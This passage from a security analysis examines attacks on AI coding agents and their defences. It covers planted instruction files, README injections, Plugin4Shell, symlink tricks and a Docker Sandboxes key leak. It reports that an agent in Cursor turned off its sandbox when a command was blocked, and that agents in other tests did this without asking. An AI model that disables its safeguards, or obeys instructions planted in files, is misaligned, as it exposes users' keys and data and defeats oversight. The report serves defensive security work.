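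The file also contained instructions to start a helper agent, which would immediately connect through the new address. With this addition, the researchers ran code within the same session in about a fifth of tests.

Claude followed the file about 50% of the time, but accounts differ on what this figure measures. Help Net Security applies it to changing the settings, Clubic to the whole chain of events, and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) to running remote code. Help Net Security's reading seems the most likely, because it gives a separate, lower figure for running code in the same session.

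None of these three accounts gives the number of attempts. If Claude followed the file in 5 of 10 attempts, the true rate could be from about 19% to 81%, at 95% confidence. With 50 of 100, the range would be about 40% to 60%. The two rates also cannot be used to rank the products, because success meant getting a package installed in one case and getting a server address changed in the other.

### What token binding would have changed

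When the user asks Codex to sort the files in Downloads, the attack with the customer's file works even if every credential is ideal. Anyone can install a public npm package without a token, and the package's code runs with the user's rights on the computer.

Step 4 of the Claude Code attack is token theft, an ordinary identity problem like the one at Drift. It is also a current problem for Anthropic, which warned in August that hackers were using stolen Claude sessions to hijack accounts (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*). NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a protocol that binds tokens to their sender, as a defence against many such thefts. The client signs a short proof for each request with its private key, and the proof includes the address the client is calling. With DPoP, the researchers' server could have copied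 the token but not the key, and Anthropic's server would have rejected a proof made for the researchers' server.

Token binding would have left the changed setting in place, so Claude Code would still have sent its prompts, with any source code in them, to the wrong server and run the commands that came back. Checking the server's identity would not have helped either, because the server was the one named in the settings. As at Drift, an intruder might also reach the private key or get the client to sign new requests.

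A list of permitted server addresses would have addressed the cause. Companies do route agents through their own gateways, which made the researchers' pretext plausible, so administrators would have to set the list and keep it where the agent cannot edit it. An agent can follow a project's coding conventions without being able to rewrite its own settings for every project on the machine. Weizman and Samet are therefore too generous to OpenAI and Anthropic when they argue that the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job.

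The researchers advise anyone who finds a planted file to assume that the token has leaked and to replace it. If the user replaces the token before removing the setting, Claude Code will send the new token to the same server.

### Trust in a whole folder

Coding agents commonly ask the user whether to trust a folder before they apply its settings, but earlier attacks bypassed this prompt. According to ETN, Check Point found that a project's settings file could run a command as soon as Claude Code opened the project. Another flaw let an attacker route the session through their own server and capture keys. Developers have fixed these flaws. Forever's CLAUDE.md caused similar rerouting without such a flaw, because the agent wrote the setting itself.

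Claude Code's folder-trust prompt also covers less than a user might expect. The Hacker News (2026) reports an attack through a repository's README file, which, unlike a settings file, does not trigger the prompt. The README recommended a security-checking script. When the user asked for a security test of the project, the agent ran the script, and the attacker's program started with no approval box. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* summarises other research in which instructions of this kind led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

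Forever's findings on embedded browsers led to an open dispute over the folder prompt. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes the situation as of 29 October 2026. A normal browser stops a page from running commands on the computer, stops a local file from reading other files, and keeps control of its own address bar. Five assistants for developers include a small browser with looser rules, so that the assistant can preview a project or read what a tab shows. Forever found that each of the five broke one of these protections.

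In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single HTML file in a project could read the rest of the disk. The attacker presents the project as a financial report, and the developer asks the assistant to set it up according to the README. The assistant offers a link to the HTML file, and the developer clicks it. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined the page to its project folder but did not confine web workers, which are background scripts that the page can start. Codex did not confine the page. On Forever's own machine, the attack collected SSH keys, which give access to servers, along with npm tokens and files of other secrets.

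Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user had agreed to trust the project folder. OpenAI had not replied to a report from July, and neither Codex nor VS Code had a fix by 29 October. Weizman replied that the trust prompt gives no protection in practice, because an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

The developers have a point, since people often open a project to run its code, and a malicious test script could steal the same keys. But someone who clicks on a report expects to read it, and has good reason to expect a browser to stop the page from accessing the disk. Anthropic was also inconsistent, declining the bug report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepting one that Noma Security filed the next day. Noma had probably found the flaw described in Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, where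 a script hidden in an HTML report could read a developer's keys through the preview pane. Anthropic rated that flaw 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it.

Weizman overstates his case too, because the prompt may still stop someone who is unsure about a stranger's repository. The prompt is a much weaker protection for the Downloads folder, because the user approves the folder once and that approval also covers files downloaded later. The WhatsApp attack exploited the same gap when the server changed a tool's description after the user had approved it.

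### Consent fatigue

If the agent instead asks about each action, it may ask so often that its user learns to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. The log then shows a human approval for each action, even though nobody considered the actions. NIST compares these repeated requests to attacks in which a criminal who has someone's password sends login requests to their phone until they approve one.

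Neither NIST nor Weizman gives a measured approval rate. A high rate would not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is malicious, a developer who approves everything makes the right choice 999 times and gets little warning that the habit is dangerous. It would be more useful to measure how often people refuse malicious requests that arrive among ordinary ones.

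Even an attentive user may not have the information needed to spot an attack. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team that used a repository with no obvious malicious code. Routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch a program from elsewhere and run it, which gave the attacker control of the machine. A person who checked each command would have seen ordinary project setup. In GitHub Copilot, Forever could put GitHub's address above a fake login form, which would have misled even a user who checked the address. GitHub fixed this on 13 October.

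Forever's test on Cursor shows that approving a command may do little to control what the agent does next. A page displayed a "Start setup" button with a command hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user approved with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October. Help Net Security reports that Forever, in its Downloads research, had seen agents do the same without asking permission.

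### Approvals worth keeping

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* recommends requiring human approval for sensitive actions and running autonomous agents in isolated virtual machines with limited network access. How well approval works depends on which actions count as sensitive. Approval is most useful when requests are rare, concern lasting changes, and can be judged from what the user already knows.

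| Request | What the user can judge |
|---|---|
| Trust this folder | Where the project came from, but not what will arrive in the folder later |
| Run this setup command | Whether it looks routine, but seldom what it will download |
| Send the agent's requests to a new address | Whether the company uses that address |
| Add a server to the settings for every project | Whether they asked for one |
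| Turn off the sandbox | Whether the task needs it |

The last three requests would have revealed the attacks on Codex and Claude Code to someone who had only asked for help with a few downloaded files. Claude Code normally asks before changing the address, so the reported 50% does not measure how many developers would have approved the change. The wording also matters, because a request to send all prompts and the login token to an unfamiliar address would look more suspicious than a request to edit a settings file.

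The harness itself has to ask these questions and block the change until it gets an answer. If the model decides when to ask, instructions in a planted file can stop it from asking. Someone also has to be there to answer. Backslash Security, another vendor, planted a line in AGENTS.md that led Codex to read cloud keys with no approval prompt. The makers have since blocked that particular text, but Backslash warns that the safety checks still depend on which mode the agent runs in. In an unattended run, the harness should refuse any change to the agent's own settings.

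NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of planned actions at the start and so is asked fewer questions later. If the plan were to sort some files, adding a new server to Codex's settings would stand out. However, the harness loads AGENTS.md before the agent makes a plan, so the plan could include the attacker's setup step as part of preparing the project. To prevent this, the harness could keep a new or altered instruction file out of the prompt until the user has read it.

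## Code execution through flaws in coding agents: OpenCode and Plugin4Shell

The AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder worked because the model followed it. An attacker who finds a bug in the harness does not need the model. A harness is ordinary software that opens web pages, downloads add-ons, writes files and starts other programs, and it has the same kinds of bugs as other software that does these things.

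A packaging mistake exposed the full source code of Claude Code on 31 March 2026. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* describes three flaws the firm then found in the code. In all three, Claude Code inserted unchecked text into a command and passed the result to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

A bug that lets an attacker run shell commands can be serious even in a coding agent, which runs such commands routinely. When the model proposes a command, the harness can require the user's approval or run the command in a sandbox, but a command that runs because of a bug in the harness can bypass both.

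### A login address that Windows ran as a command

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub. On 19 October 2026, Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in it that let a remote MCP server run code on the user's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows.

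The attack uses the first steps of an OAuth login, in which the client opens a login page in the user's browser at an address supplied by the MCP server. OpenCode used a third-party package to open the page. On Windows, the package passed the address to PowerShell, a command shell, without quoting it properly. Some characters have a special meaning in a shell unless they are quoted, such as ending one command and starting the next. An attacker who ran the MCP server could therefore supply an address that PowerShell would partly interpret as a command.

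The command runs before the user logs in or anyone issues a token. If the task is to connect OpenCode to this server, even ideal credentials would not stop the attack, because it does not use any. Authenticating the server would not help, for the same reason as in the WhatsApp attack. The user also cannot avoid the risk by choosing servers that need no login, because the attacker decides whether the server requires one.

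Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. The new version checks the scheme of the address (the "https" at the start) and includes a corrected release of the package. Pillar considers the second change the crucial one, because an attacker can put the harmful text inside a valid HTTPS address.

Pillar's researchers themselves rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10. If they used version 3.1 of the scoring system, 9.8 implies that the attack needs no action from the victim, but here someone has to connect to the attacker's server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores a very similar flaw in another MCP client on Windows at 7.3 under version 4.0.

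By 2026 this mistake was well known. JFrog had described it as CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote MCP servers. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (September 2025) showed that a malicious server could take control of a computer through Claude Code or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

### Attacks that developers leave out of their threat models

Pillar reported the OpenCode flaw privately at the end of August. About a month later, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning that it did not intend OpenCode to withstand attacks from them.

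This position is reasonable for servers that run on the user's own computer, because anyone who installs one has already let its developer run code there, as the users of postmark-mcp did. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives only what the agent sends it. Its user may reasonably worry about that data and about malicious tool descriptions, but would not expect the server to start programs on their computer. Anomaly fixed the flaw regardless of its threat model.

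Anthropic gave a similar reply to the security firm Wiz about a flaw in six coding assistants. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes an attack that uses a project containing a symbolic link, a file that redirects anything written to it to another file. The link looks like a settings file but leads to the list of keys that allow login to the developer's computer. The README contains an instruction to add a line to the settings, and an agent that follows it adds the attacker's key to that list.

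This attack works only if the model follows the README, but the harness should have made the attack visible. In Wiz's tests, Claude Code identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval box named only the harmless file. Windsurf wrote the file before its approval buttons appeared. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, but Windsurf and Augment had not when Wiz published in July 2026. Anthropic called the scenario "outside our threat model" because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. That argument is weak for the version Wiz tested, because the approval box named a different file from the one that was changed. Current versions of Claude Code warn about such links, and Anthropic says it added the warning before Wiz's report.

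VS Code had the same gap between what the user approves and what the program does. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a dialog for installing an MCP server that displayed five settings but saved five more without showing them, including one that could make the server run an attacker's code when it next started. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and updating to VS Code 1.119.1 or later fixes it.

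Some flaws in harnesses come from missing authentication. GitLab's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* covers an earlier OpenCode flaw, in which the program started a small web server on the user's computer that ran commands sent by any local program or website. If only the user's own OpenCode client should control that server, the attack fails the ideal-credentials test, since a website would have no credential to present. A related flaw in OpenCode's web interface is harder to classify. BeyondMachines' *OpenCode patches critical RCE flaw in Web UI* explains that the interface could run script hidden in formatted text, which could then reach the same kind of local server. A token would probably have helped less there, because the script ran inside an interface that was entitled to send commands.

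### What pinning a plugin promises

Plugins add commands, scripts, MCP servers and written instructions called skills to a coding agent. Red Hat (2026) points out that plugins inherit all of the user's permissions, and that the user consents only to the installation, not to each script that a skill later calls. In the arrangement Red Hat describes, updates are not pinned to a version, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

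Pinning is meant to close this gap. Git, which most developers use to store their code, identifies each saved state of a project (a commit) by a 40-character hash that changes if the code does. A plugin marketplace can review one commit and list its hash, and the agent should then install only that commit until the marketplace approves another.

On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR Security disclosed that four coding agents did not enforce this, a flaw they called Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which code they had received. Git lets developers give a branch, or line of development, almost any name, including a string that looks like a commit hash. When a branch and a commit share a name, this request gets the branch. Someone who controlled the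 plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI downloaded the right commit but then referred to it by a label that a branch could also have.

Pinning an MCP tool's description works because the client checks the description it receives against the pin. The four coding agents used the pinned hash only to request the code, without checking what they received. The fix is to add one step, in which the agent compares the hash of the code it checked out with the pin and stops if they differ.

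### How the substituted code reaches users

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the agents made the same unchecked request on every update. An attacker could wait until a plugin had passed review and gained users, submit a harmless update, and make the substitution once the marketplace had pinned that update.

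The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by writing the plugin or by taking over someone else's. AIR says its own test plugin reached more than 26,000 agents. It also reports 925 vulnerable or compromised skills, used by 134,000 agents; published summaries disagree about whether these skills were open to takeover or had already been taken over. The figures are AIR's own, and the firm sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected.

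The repository's host also matters. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. GitHub cited its rule in response to the disclosure, but IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' answer that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. The four developers had known about the flaw since June. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, compared their responses with the release notes:

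| Agent | Response by the time of disclosure | What users could learn from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, confirmed on 17 June | The release notes did not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The release notes included "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix, and no reply since June, according to AIR | GitHub's statement that its own site blocks such branch names |
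| Gemini CLI | No fix, because Google was retiring the product | Advice to move to its successor, Antigravity |

Four days after disclosure, Sakis, citing The Register, reported no CVE number and no known attack.

If the agent's task is to keep an approved plugin up to date, an attacker who wrote the plugin can still carry out the attack despite ideal credentials, because the attacker rightfully owns the repository and the agent contacts the right server. If the attacker instead took over the repository with a maintainer's stolen password or token, ideal credentials would stop the attack at the takeover.

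### An audit of one agent's source code

Individual disclosures do not show which kinds of flaw are common. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The project published 602 advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. For 446 of them, the researchers found both the fix and the faulty code it replaced.

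The researchers derived five categories of flaw from STRIDE, a standard list of threats. At each point where outside data enters the agent, they asked what the data could reach and which part of the program should have checked it.

| Category | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Prompt handling | The name of a folder goes into the system prompt unchecked |
| Tool and skill execution | Text from the model becomes part of a shell command |
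| Permission and isolation | A file path leads outside the folder that the tool should stay in |
| Network and communication | A password or key ends up in a log |
| Authentication and authorisation | A function acts without checking who is asking |

The OpenCode login flaw belongs in the second category. Plugin4Shell probably does too, since that category includes the code that loads skills.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for flaws. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write the rules and the 217 later ones to test them. With only their standard rules, Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the later advisories and CodeQL flagged 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised these rates to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. The scoring was generous, because any warning in a file changed by the repair counted as a detection, even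 if the warning concerned something else.

When the researchers ran the scanners on OpenClaw's code as of June, each produced more than 3,400 warnings. One reviewer checked 50 of the warnings and judged six correct, meaning the code matched the pattern the rule described. The reviewer did not show that an attacker could exploit any of the six, so the audit's only confirmed flaws are the 446 that OpenClaw had already disclosed.

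The paper does not give the share of advisories in each category, but it counts their standard weakness labels. Authorisation bypass is the most common, with 77 of 446 advisories (17%). Adding the other labels for missing or faulty authentication and authorisation brings the total to 136 (30%), and adding the general access control label brings it to 157 (35%). These sums assume one label per advisory and omit rare labels, so they support only a rough estimate of about a third.

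About a third of the disclosed flaws in OpenClaw concern the rules for who may do what, and most of the rest would remain even if those rules were perfect. Advisories record bugs rather than attacks, so this share does not measure how often attackers exploit each kind of flaw. It also does not describe the flaws in any particular installation, since users who keep OpenClaw up to date no longer have most of them. Other agents may have a different mix. A project's advisories also depend on what researchers look for and how much the developers publish, so OpenClaw might look far less safe than a project that fixes flaws without disclosing them.

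Better credentials would also not fix all of that third, because many of these flaws are missing checks, like the one in Quarkslab's medical assistant. A function that never checks who is making a request will accept one with no token at all, so issuing better tokens does not help.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can still be attacked through its other code even if its model refuses every dangerous prompt. In one example that supports this well, the program writes a web address containing a secret into an error message. Their example of the folder name in the system prompt does not support the claim, because the attacker's text reaches the model.

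### Safe calls and verified code

The well-established fix for the OpenCode flaw is to start the browser through the operating system and pass the address as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it. Pillar recommends this over trying to recognise harmful addresses. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* notes that many programming languages include a safe way to open a browser, and that the danger comes from third-party packages that do the same job. OpenCode's shell call was inside such a package, so a review of only OpenCode's own code could easily have missed it.

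Checking the hash after download stops Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security reports that AIR thinks only the agent can do this reliably, because the agent fetches the code. A stricter harness would repeat the check every time it loads the plugin, which would also catch a script that altered the plugin's files after installation, much as MemoryTrap's installation script altered memory files. Neither check protects against a plugin that downloads more code while running.

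Verification also guarantees only that the user gets what the marketplace reviewed. The review may miss harmful content, especially in skills, where it can be a sentence of plain English. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites an analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, and adds that traditional scanners often miss instructions written as prose. So the true number could be higher.

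A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the code, whereas a hash only identifies it. For a flaw in conventional software, Securitum recommends signing the list of updates so that nobody can tamper with it. For plugins, that list would contain the pinned hashes, and a signature would protect it if an intruder got into the server that distributes it. Signing would not have stopped Plugin4Shell, because the list was correct and the agents did not compare the code with it. A signature from the plugin's author would also not protect against a malicious author. The marketplace's signature would give more protection, provided that it covers the exact code the marketplace reviewed.

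### Advisories and updates

Anomaly fixed the OpenCode flaw without a CVE number or a security advisory. Companies commonly find outdated software with tools that check what they have installed against lists of known vulnerabilities, and Pillar warned that these tools would not flag the affected versions. OpenCode's code is public, so an attacker can learn of the flaw from the fix on the day it appears, while users who get no notice may remain unaware of it. This weakens the case for keeping quiet for a few weeks to let users update before attackers find out.

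Claude Code's silent fix did less harm because the program updates itself and AIR waited three months before publishing. But companies that test updates before installing them could not tell from the release notes that this one was urgent.

Automatic updates need separate settings for the harness and its plugins. Harness updates come from a developer whose code the user already runs, and delaying them prolongs exposure to known flaws. Plugin updates can come from hundreds of authors, and Plugin4Shell used automatic plugin updates to deliver its code. Trent advises turning these off wherever the agent does not fully verify them. Copilot users who do this are still exposed when they manually update a plugin that does not come from GitHub. Gemini CLI will never get a fix, so its users have to replace it or confine it to an environment where running the wrong code would do little damage.

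## Docker Sandboxes: credentials exposed without a sandbox escape

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine, on the developer's computer or in the cloud, and keeps the developer's keys outside it. On 30 November 2026, the security firm Endor Labs disclosed a flaw that let an attacker obtain those keys without breaking out of the virtual machine. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a leak that starts with an agent kit, an add-on that the developer had approved once.

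### What each control restricts

Products like Docker Sandboxes combine several controls, all designed on the assumption that an attacker may already have misled the agent or got code running beside it, for instance through a bug in the harness.

| Control | What it restricts | The attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The files, programs and connections that code can see, although the code shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system) | Runs code inside, but cannot exploit the kernel or the container software |
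| Virtual machine | The same things, with a separate kernel for each machine | Runs code inside, perhaps as administrator, but cannot exploit the software that runs the machine |
| Network allowlist | The outside addresses that code can contact | Runs code inside, but cannot receive data through any approved address |
| Credential proxy | Possession of secret keys | Can read everything inside and wants to take a key away |

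The assumption that containers isolate the code inside them has proved wrong several times. Docker lists a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts containers, that let a malicious container reach the host's files. A 2025 flaw in Docker Desktop let a malicious container launch other containers.

Docker Sandboxes uses the other three controls. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, each virtual machine has its own kernel and file system, and its network is closed by default. The agent can run any command inside its virtual machine, even as administrator.

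### How the proxy adds a key

Anyone can write a kit, which defines an agent's environment or adds tools to it. Docker says a kit can specify network access, credentials, settings and commands.

According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the developer stores a key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain, and the kit's agent receives only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks whether it matches a service named in the kit. If it does, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

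The developer must give approval before a third-party kit first uses a key. Docker Sandboxes saves that approval in a file, along with the domains the key may go to. An entry might allow the Anthropic key to go only to api.anthropic.com. According to its documentation as of August 2026, Docker Sandboxes prompts the developer again whenever a kit requests a domain that the file does not cover.

### The check that left out the destination

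According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker Sandboxes no longer worked as promised from version 0.43.0. On later runs, it checked only whether the developer had approved the service and did not compare the destination with the approved domains.

An attacker who wrote a kit, or took over someone else's, could therefore publish an update that gave the attacker's server as the address for Anthropic. The table follows one request from a kit changed this way.

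| Stage | Before the fix | From version 0.55.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's earlier approval | Anthropic key, for api.anthropic.com | The same |
| Destination in the updated kit | The attacker's server | The same |
| Check on the next run | Has the developer approved Anthropic? Yes | Has the developer approved this destination for the Anthropic key? No |
| Agent's request | Contains the placeholder | Contains the placeholder, if the agent sends it at all |
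| What the proxy does | Adds the real key and sends the request to the attacker | Does not add the key |

The two checks differ in their inputs:

before: *add the key* if approved(service)

after: *add the key* if approved(service, type of credential, destination)

The type of credential matters because the new version keeps separate lists of destinations for API keys and OAuth tokens. It also treats an approval as missing if it names no destination.

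In the support agent's case, nobody had recorded why the agent was making the request, so the access decision could not take the reason into account. Here the program had saved the list of destinations the developer approved, but the check did not use it.

Docker had applied the same rule elsewhere. NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3* describes a setting that dropped credentials for unapproved domains when the user created a sandbox. Docker says that on 3 November, four weeks before the fix, version 0.51.0 stopped filling in custom secrets that had no destination.

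The network allowlist probably gave little protection. A kit specifies the credentials and network access it needs, so the same update could request both. An allowlist that the company manages separately could have blocked the attacker's server.

### Who was affected

The flaw affected 13 services whose integrations shared the faulty code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Cursor. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs demonstrated the leak with a test Anthropic credential. A thief could run up charges on a developer's account with a model provider, or read private code if a GitHub token allowed it. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10.

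Docker had released version 0.39.0 on 19 August, so the faulty code was in use for less than 15 weeks. PCQuest says the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. That is weak reassurance, because the log recorded an ordinary permitted connection without showing that the proxy had added a key. To detect an attack, a developer would have had to notice an unfamiliar address or unexpected charges.

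SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review the approvals they have given, and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. The log would not show a theft, so anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version has good reason to replace their keys even if they see none.

Kits in the oldest format, which Docker still supports, may need separate attention. As of August, they received their credentials without an approval record. Unless that has changed, the new check has nothing to compare their destinations with.

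### The ideal-credentials test

Suppose the task is to run an approved kit with an Anthropic key. Like the Drift theft, the attack fails the ideal-credentials test because the attacker gets a copy of the developer's key. The other properties of ideal credentials would have helped less.

Attackers can use a leaked key before it expires, even if it lasts only an hour. In an experiment, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 software images on public registries. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round, bots used half of the AWS keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes.

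By contrast, bots tested the OpenAI keys, left them alone for weeks and then emptied an account in a day, perhaps after somebody had resold the keys. Key expiry would stop that kind of theft, but not theft by the owner of a malicious kit, whose server could receive a new key each time the old one expired.

Narrow permissions offer similarly limited protection. In the second round, the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys incurred no charges for model use. But a coding agent's key has to allow model use, so a thief could still run up charges on a key scoped to the agent's task. A spending limit would cap the loss.

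Binding the API keys to their holder with a scheme like DPoP would have worked better, but the keys in this case are bearer credentials, which anyone who obtains them can use. Such a scheme would also have worked better against the theft of Claude Code's login tokens.

This case counts against a sharp division between identity controls and runtime security. Docker Sandboxes is a runtime product, and its virtual machine worked as intended. The fault was in one of the product's authorisation checks, which Docker corrected. A change in the software that the developer ran exposed the fault, so a runtime control might also have prevented the theft. Docker has let users verify signatures on kits since version 0.39.0. As with plugins, an author's signature does not protect against a malicious author, but someone else reviewing each update could have caught the new address.

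The same kit can still carry out other attacks after the fix. It runs inside the sandbox with the developer's project and can make requests to Anthropic with the developer's key. These attacks would work even with ideal credentials, and the harm they do depends on the remaining controls.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

A virtual machine confines most changes to itself, so inside a sandbox, MemoryTrap's installation script would normally have reached only the sandbox's own memory and settings files. Those files disappear when the developer deletes the sandbox.

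The project folder is the main exception. OSTechNix notes that Docker shares it with the sandbox for reading and writing, so a change made inside the sandbox appears on the host at once. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that trusted programs outside a sandbox may later act on files an agent wrote inside it. The developer can instead give the agent its own copy of the project and review the changes before bringing them back. This takes an extra step, and with Docker the sandbox must be running at the time.

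Docker also lets sandboxes share a store of skills, and new sandboxes can write to it unless the user opts out. As @IT explains, a skill altered in one sandbox becomes input to the next sandbox that loads it, much like a poisoned memory. Opting out prevents this, but the user must then supply skills to each sandbox separately.

Flaws can make a sandbox's boundary weaker than its settings specify. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes one that let code inside a sandbox write to a host folder the user had attached as read-only. INCIBE lists it as medium severity, 5.7 out of 10.

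The virtual machine takes up disk space and slows some file operations. In August, Docker reduced the space that a Claude sandbox needs by about 3.9 GB. Checking a file's status can require a round trip between the virtual machine and the host, which slows the agent's searches of large projects. NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.32.0* describes a cache that avoids these round trips for sandboxes with their own copy of the project. The computer must also support virtualisation, which rules out some Windows installations that run in a virtual machine.

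### Outbound network limits

An allowlist stops sandboxed code from contacting an attacker's server directly if it covers every kind of traffic. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that, until version 0.33.0, Docker's allowlist covered web requests but not DNS lookups, which translate a site's name into a network address. Code can send data out in the name it looks up, because that name travels to a server that the domain's owner may control.

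An attacker can still use approved services. An allowlist containing GitHub would have permitted every step of the GitHub demonstration. EchoLeak similarly bypassed a list of approved image sites by sending its request through Microsoft Teams.

GitLab, whose Duo Agent Platform runs coding agents in a sandbox, warns that each approved service extends an agent's reach, because an agent that takes over the service can also use its connections. A long allowlist can therefore be nearly as open as no list. Docker's rules can also check the path and query in a web address, so they can allow reads from one repository and block the rest. They cannot detect whether text in a permitted request came from a private file, because that would require labels on the data inside the agent.

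Allowlists need upkeep because a project that adds a package from a new source will fail to build until someone approves the address. Each failure is a reason to approve a wider range of addresses. Some company firewalls that inspect encrypted traffic also blocked or stalled connections from Docker Sandboxes, so Docker changed how the sandboxes connect and added a compatibility setting.

If GitLab's sandbox cannot start, for example because the job lacks the necessary privileges, the agent runs without it and GitLab logs a warning. Since GitLab 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. This is safer, but a fault in the sandbox then stops everyone's agents. The setting also doesn't guarantee that agents are sandboxed when a project uses its own software image, because the project then decides which copy of the sandbox program runs.

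A project's setup script runs before GitLab's sandbox takes effect. GitLab notes that the script can access the OAuth token of whoever started the job, and recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the file that contains the script.

### Keys that code can use but not copy

When its checks work, a credential proxy lets malicious code use a key temporarily but not steal it. Docker treats SSH keys similarly, so code in the sandbox can have the host sign a login with the key but cannot read the key. Once the developer stops the sandbox, the attacker has no key to reuse. Until then, malicious code can do whatever the service permits, and its requests reach the service as valid requests from the developer.

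The proxy also helps when malicious code tries to send private files to the attacker's account at an approved model provider by using the attacker's own API key. The proxy overwrites the key, so the request should reach the developer's account instead.

These protections do not help if the real key enters the sandbox another way. Until Docker Sandboxes version 0.37.1, in July 2026, connecting to a sandbox over SSH could forward the developer's OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub keys into it by default. Docker's proxy also does not handle OAuth logins for third-party agents, so a user who logs in to one from inside a sandbox leaves the real token there. Daytona (2026), another sandbox provider, told customers in April to replace API keys that may have been exposed in sandboxes where code could run as administrator.

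Services usually expect the key in the request's header, but some expect it in the body. For these, Docker offers an experimental option that replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to an approved address. This is riskier than the ordinary method because an agent could include the placeholder in a comment, and the proxy's substitution would then reveal the key if the service publishes or returns what it receives. Docker recommends the ordinary method wherever it works.

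Docker argues in *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* that an agent should have access only to the credential for its model provider, and that all others belong to the tools around it. With fewer keys available to the agent, a leaking proxy does less damage, although a misled agent can still call those tools. By default, however, Docker makes stored secrets available to all sandboxes. Limiting each secret to one sandbox is safer, but the developer must then set up the key again for every new sandbox.

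Approvals also take time, and nobody is there to give them during an unattended run. If a third-party kit needs a key that the developer has not approved, Docker starts the sandbox without the key, and the agent may be unable to do its work. Developers can write the approval file in advance, but they then have to get the destinations right themselves, because no prompt will show them what the kit requested.

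## What better identity controls would have changed in each case

Docker Sandboxes leaked keys because one of its checks ignored the destination, and better identity controls could have prevented this. They would not have protected the company data that Copilot leaked, because every permission check had worked.

The table applies the same question to the main cases. Its last column covers more than the ideal-credentials test, because better identity controls can help investigators or limit the harm even when the attack still works. The column also includes the effects of giving an agent its own account on the developer's computer.

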